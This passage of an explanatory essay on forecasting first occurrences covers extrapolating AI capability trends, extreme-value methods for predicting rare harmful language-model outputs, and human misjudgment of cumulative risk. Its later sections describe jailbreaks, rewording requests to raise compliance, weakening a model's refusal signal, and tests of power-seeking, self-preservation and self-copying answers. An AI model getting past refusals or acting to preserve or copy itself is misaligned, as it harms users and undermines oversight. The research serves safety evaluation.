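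Suppose a threshold lies one unit above today's level, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the deadline is in 1.5 years. Let the noise σ be 0.25 units for one year, an illustrative value. The expected position at the deadline is 0.825, with a standard deviation of 0.306. The chance of being above the threshold at the deadline is 28%, and the chance of having crossed it at some point by then is 34%. Doubling the first probability would give 57%, which is much too high because, with a rising trend, a level that has crossed the threshold is unlikely to be back below it at the deadline.

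The slope is also uncertain, so the table varies it and holds the noise at 0.25. The lowest and highest slopes come from Ho and colleagues' search for a change in the trend, which dated the change to April 2024.

| Slope, units per year | Above the threshold after 1.5 years | Crossed within 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.352 (before April 2024) | 6% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 14% | 18% |
| 0.55 | 28% | 34% |
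| 0.67 | 51% | 57% |
| 0.689 (after April 2024) | 54% | 60% |

If the slope has a normal distribution that matches the 95% interval, the average chance of crossing by the deadline is 34.5%, compared with 33.9% for a known slope of 0.55, because the effects of low and high slopes nearly cancel. Slope uncertainty matters more when there is less noise. With σ = 0.1, it raises the chance of crossing from 9% to 13%. The deadline comes before the expected crossing at 1.8 years, so a wider spread puts more probability on dates before the deadline. For a deadline well after the expected crossing, the same uncertainty would lower the chance.

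The interval assumes that one straight line describes the whole period. If the slope changed in 2024, the relevant figure is 60%, far outside anything that averaging over the interval would suggest. The evidence for a change is only suggestive, because Ho and colleagues' detection method falsely detected one in 38% of simulated histories with a constant slope.

### Records move in jumps

The extra six points between 28% and 34% come from paths that cross the threshold and then fall back below it. A published best score is a running maximum and cannot fall, so the chance that it crosses the threshold by the deadline equals the chance that it is above the threshold at the deadline. The slope of 0.55 comes only from models that set a new record at release. If a forecaster applies that slope to the record and uses the standard deviation of 0.306 as the uncertainty about the record at the deadline,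 the estimate is therefore 28%.

The correction does belong in forecasts of numbers that can fall, such as share prices or a leading Arena score that moves as new votes arrive. Even then, a forecaster who checks only weekly values should use a smaller correction than one who counts every momentary crossing.

Unlike Brownian motion, records also stay flat until a company releases a better model. Suppose four leading models a year appear at random times, each with a 30% chance of clearing a nearby threshold. The hazard is then 1.2 per year, and the chance of a crossing within six months is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. If the forecaster learns that no company will release a model before the deadline, the chance falls to nearly zero, however steep the trend. Release schedules can therefore matter more than the slope when the record is close to a threshold. A smooth trend is a reasonable approximation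 when the threshold is far enough away that many releases fall within the window.

METR also has to measure a new model before the model can affect its published figures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models entirely. A question about those figures can therefore resolve no even if a model good enough to cross the threshold already exists.

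### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, again in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

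Because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, its logarithm serves as X(t), and the distance to a threshold is measured in doublings. METR's original study found a doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, contains METR's latest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching a working month would take about two more doublings, or roughly seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the original pace.

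Measurement error shifts these dates. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mostly because the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the set of about 230. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced this estimate to just over seven hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved reduced it from 12 hours to nine, even though that is a better performance, because the fitted curve became steeper. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twofold error in the horizon moves the apparent crossing date by 3.6 months.

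An error that affects all models equally changes the predicted date but not the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope is therefore better established than the current level, at least under the errors tested. An error that grew with task difficulty could still change the slope, for instance if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

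Random errors also raise the published record. Suppose five models each have a true score 0.1 below a threshold, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each model has a 16% chance of scoring above the threshold by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 58%. This is realistic, since Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other. Forecasters should include this luck when predicting the published score and remove it when predicting real ability.

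Even when capability rises steadily, a percentage score rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, so a forecaster who extends a straight line through the percentages will expect high scores too early. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more added capability than going from 50% to 90%. Mistakes in the answer key can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%, so a threshold of 98% may be out of reach for every model. METR's horizon has no upper limit in principle, but in May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

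Even a perfectly measured time horizon may not match the milestone. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon before it could replace a researcher for a month.

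A forecaster can handle this by treating the threshold as uncertain. In the capability example, suppose the milestone is equally likely to correspond to 0.7, 1 or 1.3 units above today's level. The chances of being there after 1.5 years are 66%, 28% and 6%, and the forecast is their average, 33%. Varying the threshold across these three values changes the probability more than varying the slope across its 95% interval.

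### The dispute over the shape of the trend

All of these calculations extrapolate a trend that may change. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted the time horizons of 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The fit placed the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

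Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation, modeling ability as the product of a language model's basic capability and its capability for step-by-step reasoning, each following a sigmoid. The product can keep growing almost exponentially as long as a new technology takes over when the previous one levels off. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for basic capability and June 2026 for reasoning. They presented this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, though *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

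In a first-passage forecast, the choice of growth curve can determine whether the event is predicted to happen at all. A curve that levels off below the threshold never crosses it, however long the forecast window, while one that keeps growing exponentially eventually will.

The sigmoid's fit was weak evidence for a ceiling. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured error in the horizons themselves, where the few largest values dominate. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors are not directly comparable. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential, and they tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

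Early data also do little to constrain a ceiling. Doubling a sigmoid's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later barely changes the curve well before the inflection. METR gives the resulting sensitivity of the fit as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid.

Later models exceeded the fitted sigmoid. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the sigmoid with the next model released after the analysis and treats the paper as a prime example of announcing a plateau too early. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the estimated inflection, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, about seven hours, is well above that. By November 2026, five months after the date Ge and colleagues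 had estimated for the inflection of reasoning, the horizon had reached about a working week and was still doubling every 3.6 months. This rules out the simple sigmoid they fitted, though not a later plateau.

Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who don't know what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. This gives a trend that began in 2019 a 22% chance of ending within two years. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule uses the same calculation, with seven years elapsed and two ahead. The answer depends on when the trend began. If the current slope dates from April 2024, it has about a 43% chance of changing within two years.

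The growth rate could also increase. Epoch AI, a research group, compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so that slowdown had not appeared by November.

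In an investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI as speeding up AI research while each further advance becomes harder to find. Gains reinforce themselves only if the first effect is larger than the second. The growth trend alone does not show whether this is happening, because more computing power or more researchers can produce rapid growth without such feedback, and feedback can begin before it is visible in the trend. Feedback can also end when research becomes hard enough. Forecasting what comes next therefore requires evidence about the causes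 of the trend as well as its slope.

Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, without assuming its shape. Each doubling added a nearly constant amount of difficulty except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures.

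This does not support a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, and their direct estimates of the models' abilities, after rescaling, almost coincide with METR's horizons. The problem is with thresholds beyond the measured range, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that take a month or a year. Models could pass those thresholds much sooner than the doubling time implies if difficulty levels off again, or much later if it rises more steeply.

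### From a trend to a distribution of dates

The AI Futures Project combines several such trends into forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based this forecast on METR's time horizon, but it is unclear what horizon the milestone requires.

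The forecast is also sensitive to whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR (2026) pointed out in January that there is little data on this. A horizon that starts at one week and doubles every 3.6 months reaches 50 working weeks in 20 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 50 working weeks in 16 months and becomes infinite after 36.

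In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of setting the threshold in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favorite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple form of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to November 2027. With the 5-month doubling time but a present uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

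To get a distribution, the forecasters put a range of values on each input and run the model many times with different draws. Each run gives an arrival date, and the share of runs that arrive by a given date is the model's probability of arrival by then. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the inputs rather than random movement along the way. Since a run follows a rising path that crosses the threshold once, it needs no reflection correction. The AI Futures Project then combines the results of its three methods, using weights that each author chooses.

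Forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, which imply an average hazard of about 0.27 per year until 2030 and 0.14 per year over the following five years. The hazard falls partly because, if the milestone has not arrived by 2030, the slower runs are more likely to be right. The AI Futures Project also expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the later arrival dates further apart.

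In August the three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a model of research progress. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.

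The forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved sharply on November 10 in response to METR's finding about Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's contribution is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025.

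All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

New information about one input thus moved the forecast by more than a year in under three months. That input is uncertain, because METR's investigation covered one company and the 80% share of the acceleration attributed to AI is a guess. If AI caused half of the acceleration, the same arithmetic would give a speedup of 1.45 instead of 1.7. If AI caused 80% but the total acceleration was 1.3, which METR also said would not surprise it, the speedup would be 1.24.

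## Extreme-value models and their tests on language models

A trend is of little use for forecasting behavior that a language model shows in one query out of a million. Suppose a developer tests such a model on 10,000 queries and then releases it, and users send ten million. The behavior has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or 1%, chance of appearing during testing and a 99.995% chance of appearing after release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of tests but works after perhaps a million attempts by users.

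The developer will almost certainly see no failures in testing, so counting them gives no warning. But if the developer can measure how close each query came to producing a failure, they can use extreme value theory instead. They use the highest measurements to estimate how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out, then extrapolate that pattern to a larger number of queries.

### Maxima and exceedances

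The three limiting distributions for the maximum of many independent draws share one formula, the generalized extreme value distribution. It gives the chance that the maximum is at most x:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location and σ the scale, and the formula applies where the bracket is positive. The shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive (the Fréchet family), the tail falls only as a power of x, so a new record can be far above the old one. If ξ is zero (the Gumbel family), the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)) and the tail falls roughly exponentially. If ξ is negative (the reverse Weibull family), no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, notes that the maximum must follow this distribution if it converges, but that it need not converge.

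A forecaster who keeps only the maximum of each batch throws away most of the data. The other standard approach uses every value above a high threshold u. For the same distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes exp(−y/β) when ξ = 0. The shape ξ is the same as before, and β sets the scale of the excesses.

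This turns extreme values into a hazard rate. If values above u arrive independently at a rate of λ per unit of exposure, values above a higher level b arrive at λ times the chance that an exceedance of u also exceeds b. The probability of at least one by exposure t is therefore

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt[1 + ξ(b − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)).

Suppose a company's monitoring software gives every conversation a risk score. Scores exceed the threshold u about 12 times a year, the scale β is 1 point, and a score 4 points above u would be a serious failure. If the shape ξ is 0, the expected number of such failures is 12 × e⁻⁴ = 0.22 a year, so the chance of at least one is 20%. With ξ = 0.25 the chance is 53%, and with ξ = −0.2 it is 0.4%. But the expected numbers of scores more than 1 point above u are 4.4, 4.9 and 3.9 a year for these three values of ξ, which are too close to distinguish with one year of data.

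### From test queries to a larger deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this approach to elicitation probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the query makes the model produce a specified behavior. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once.

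The tester first estimates this probability for every test query by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. If the behavior is one particular sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's successive tokens (words or parts of words). This takes one pass through the model and works even when the probability is far too small to estimate by sampling.

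Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. An extrapolated score therefore always converts back into a valid probability. They assume that for high scores the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ and a is negative. This is a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0. They draw the line by ordinary least squares through only the ten highest scores in the test set.

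For the score that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n. Solving for this score and converting it back gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

As a result, every tenfold increase in n multiplies log pₙ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds.

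| One query in | has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test set |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test set |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | extrapolation |

Jones and colleagues use such a curve for three forecasts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and the behavior frequency is the share of queries above a chosen probability. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once:

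1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Only the aggregate risk can be used to answer a first-occurrence question. In the example, if the line holds for all queries, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would then have a 0.13% chance of producing the behavior, and a deployment of a million queries would have a 74% chance. About nine tenths of the average comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, few of which would appear in a test set of 1,000.

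### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models and their base models, which had not had safety training. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the results with a log-normal baseline. The baseline assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution, so it extrapolates from ordinary queries as well as extreme ones.

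They measured errors in orders of magnitude, because a forecast of one in 100 million for a risk of one in 10,000 has an absolute error of only 0.0001. The average error for the worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the baseline. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. For the average error to be 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% were within a factor of 10 with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries.

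The method improved most on the baseline in forecasting the behavior frequency, where its average error was about a factor of 6 and the baseline's was a factor of several thousand. In forecasting the aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries to as many as 500,000 deployment queries, the method was off by a factor of 20 on average (1.3 orders of magnitude), and the baseline by a factor of more than 300.

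Most of these results use the probability of one fixed sentence, which underestimates the risk because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a topic-specific keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest. When the worst query's probability exceeded 50% only in deployment, the forecasts predicted this three quarters of the time.

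Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. A model that picks a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question may behave differently when it can act.

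A practical trial gave weaker results. The forecasts were used to predict whether spending a fixed budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the more dangerous query. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two outcomes differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

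### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

Only 34% of the worst-query forecasts for the dangerous topics were too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed that the fitting method itself pushes forecasts up, even if the tail is exactly a straight line. One reason is that random variation in the ten highest scores flattens the fitted line, so it reaches a survival probability of one in n at a higher score.

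Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this bias. If the deployment is 100 times as large as the test set, the average forecast equals the correct forecast for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This factor roughly doubles with each further tenfold increase in deployment size. Jones and colleagues thought their forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but the factor would be about 86 for a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion.

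A developer may prefer overestimates, because underestimates can miss real failures. But overestimates create false alarms and send auditors to the wrong place, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

A curved tail causes another error. The maximum of normally distributed scores belongs to the Gumbel family, but the logarithm of the scores' survival function keeps bending downward, so extrapolating it with a straight line again gives forecasts that are too high. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to several measures of real ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts ranged from somewhat too low to far too high. The forecasts for a toxicity score were the worst, probably because such scores have a ceiling that the test set did not reach.

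The dangerous error is underestimating the risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 is far more likely than the rest to cause a failure. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test set has none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries. A generalized Pareto fit with a free shape parameter can handle a heavier tail, but Schwarzer and Niekum note that it cannot reveal a group of queries missing from the test set.

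Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. The training penalized forecast errors and blocked changes that would have made failures more likely. The squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell about 60-fold, and the chance of a leak fell to almost zero. With a model about 13 times larger, the forecast error fell only by a factor of 1.4. The test used new passwords but the same types of attack as the training, so it doesn't show whether the method helps against unanticipated types of attack.

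### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts also depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of compute to measure by sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes comply with. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74%. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of samples also changed which of two models looked safer.

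Importance sampling makes such measurements possible with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues create a less safe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. They sample answers from this copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that is 10,000 times as likely from the copy counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers, as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

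With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for similar accuracy. The method does not need Jones and colleagues' fixed sentences, but it requires access to the model's weights and another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a measured rate of one in a million is unreliable.

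ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* describes an earlier study of the problem by Wu and Hilton (2024), who estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose one particular token. Importance sampling did best. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), presented at ICML, uses a method that needs no altered copy of the model. According to Angell and colleagues, the method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through possible answers and favors those that score higher on the behavior of interest. The experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they show that the technique works on rare outputs but do not test it on harmful ones.

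Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe copy, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original's share increases, so they measure the rate in blends where compliance is common and extend the line to the original. The 30-fold reduction in rollouts is for the easier task of separating requests that the model never answered in 100,000 attempts from those it answered at least once, not for estimating the rate itself.

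Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) repeatedly keep the prompts with the most extreme results and generate similar ones. If they keep the top tenth at each of three stages, and 20% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method needs no access to a model's internals. But the prompts come from an artificial random process, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers used a different one, so they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

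### When queries and users change

A first-occurrence forecast uses a probability averaged over the queries that people will send. A precise elicitation probability for one query does not give that average, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern in Jones and colleagues' results may come more from the mix of queries in the data set than from the model. If so, the pattern could change with a different group of users even if the model stayed the same.

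Small changes in the mix of queries can matter. If 1% of queries shift to a type with 100 times the usual risk, the average risk roughly doubles. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses this by taking real conversations from a recent deployment and having the new model write the next response. The developer can then compare the predicted rate of misbehavior with the actual rate after release. The method uses realistic queries but still counts failures directly, and Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when failures are very rare. If 100,000 conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

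Testing mostly on difficult inputs can reveal differences that such a count would miss. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a form of importance sampling over inputs and found that failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. These rates also hold only for the chosen distribution of questions.

A more serious problem is that users may reword a request after a refusal. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 versions of each harmful request without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the chance of compliance by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording to 28% with the best version, which reduces the average number of attempts needed from about 8 million to about four. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers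 who do not learn from earlier answers, so their forecasts are likely to be too low for determined attackers.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and used it to predict the highest elicitation probability among the rest. If a share F of the test queries have an elicitation probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of one in the test set. The method makes no assumption about the tail, so it assigns zero probability to a query riskier than any tested.

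Dependence between queries can lower the chance of a first occurrence, just as dependence between developers can. Suppose a developer expects an average of two harmful answers a year. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. If they come in clusters of ten, for instance because people copy a successful prompt from each other, there are on average 0.2 clusters a year and the chance falls to 18%. The average is still two harmful answers a year, but most years have none and a few have many. Repeating a query to a model that always gives its most likely answer also doesn't raise the chance of a harmful answer, because the model gives the same answer each time.

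### From queries to dates

To turn a forecast over queries into one over time, a forecaster needs the number of relevant queries per day, v(t). The total by time t is N(t), which is v(t) added up over the window. If p̄ is the average elicitation probability and the outcomes are independent,

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−p̄N(t)).

The hazard rate is p̄v(t), so the date of the first harmful answer depends as much on usage as on the model. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is then 1 per day. They treat this as a daily probability of about 1, but the chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day is 63%.

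"Relevant" means queries of the kind in the test set. Applying a rate measured on harmful requests to all the billions of queries people send language models each day would greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose a model receives 2 billion queries a day, one in 2,000 is relevant, and the average elicitation probability for relevant queries is one in a billion. The hazard is then 0.001 per day. The chance of a first occurrence is 31% within a year and reaches 50% after 693 days (about 23 months).

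If usage doubles every six months, the model receives 2.16 times as many relevant queries over the year. The one-year chance rises to 55%, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 11 months instead of 23. Developers also replace models often, so the cumulative hazard is the sum of p̄ × N over successive models. A forecast for the next two years therefore requires a guess about models that nobody can test yet.

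Errors in the elicitation probability are an even larger source of uncertainty. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the estimated aggregate risk was off by a factor of 20 on average. If the rate in this example were 20 times higher, the chance within a year would be 99.9%, and the 50% point would come after 35 days. If it were 20 times lower, the chance within a year would be 1.8%, and the 50% point would come after 38 years. If the low, middle and high rates are equally likely, the forecast is the average of the three probabilities, or 44%.

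## Experiments on how people judge cumulative and maximum probabilities

Many first-occurrence forecasts come from people who use none of these formulas. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, usually by telling participants the chance of an event in one try or one year and asking for the chance over several tries or years. The researchers therefore know the correct answer, whereas the correct probability for a forecast about AI is almost never known.

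### Bets on compound events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets, which all involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| Winning result | Red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
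|---|---|---|
| One draw is red | 50% | 50% |
| Seven draws in a row are red | 90% | 48% |
| At least one of seven draws is red | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. In both comparisons the majority chose the bet that was less likely to win. A dislike of complicated bets cannot explain this, because people preferred one of the two complicated bets to the simple one.

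Drawing seven reds in seven draws from the 90% bag is as likely as drawing no reds in seven draws from the 10% bag. Overestimating the chance of a long run without an event is therefore the same error as underestimating the chance that the event happens at least once. The bets show only the direction of the error, because someone who prefers the 50% bet might put the chance of at least one red at 49% or at 15%.

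Tversky and Kahneman explained the choices by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In the marble bets, the number at hand is the chance of red on one draw, so people who start from 10% end up below the correct 52%, and people who start from 90% end up above the correct 48%.

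Tversky and Kahneman expected the same error in judgments about complex systems, which can fail if any one part fails. If a reactor has 1,000 essential parts and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. That is about 950 times the chance for a single part, which a person might use as a starting point.

### How people work out a cumulative risk

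Later researchers asked for numbers instead of bets and found errors in both directions. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews studies by Doyle from 1997. Doyle gave people the yearly chance that a natural disaster would hit their home, such as 0.5%, and asked for the chance of at least one hit in periods of up to 50 years. About 16% of them did not realize that the chance had to rise with the length of the period, and 28% did not realize this in similar questions about contraception. Nobody used the correct method. The most popular method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, which overestimates the chance and gave some people answers above 100%.

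The table compares that method with another common mistake, which is to give the one-period chance whatever the length of the window.

| Risk per period | Periods | Correct chance of at least one | One-period chance repeated | Chances added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 5 | 23% | 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 3 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 66% | 30% | 90% |

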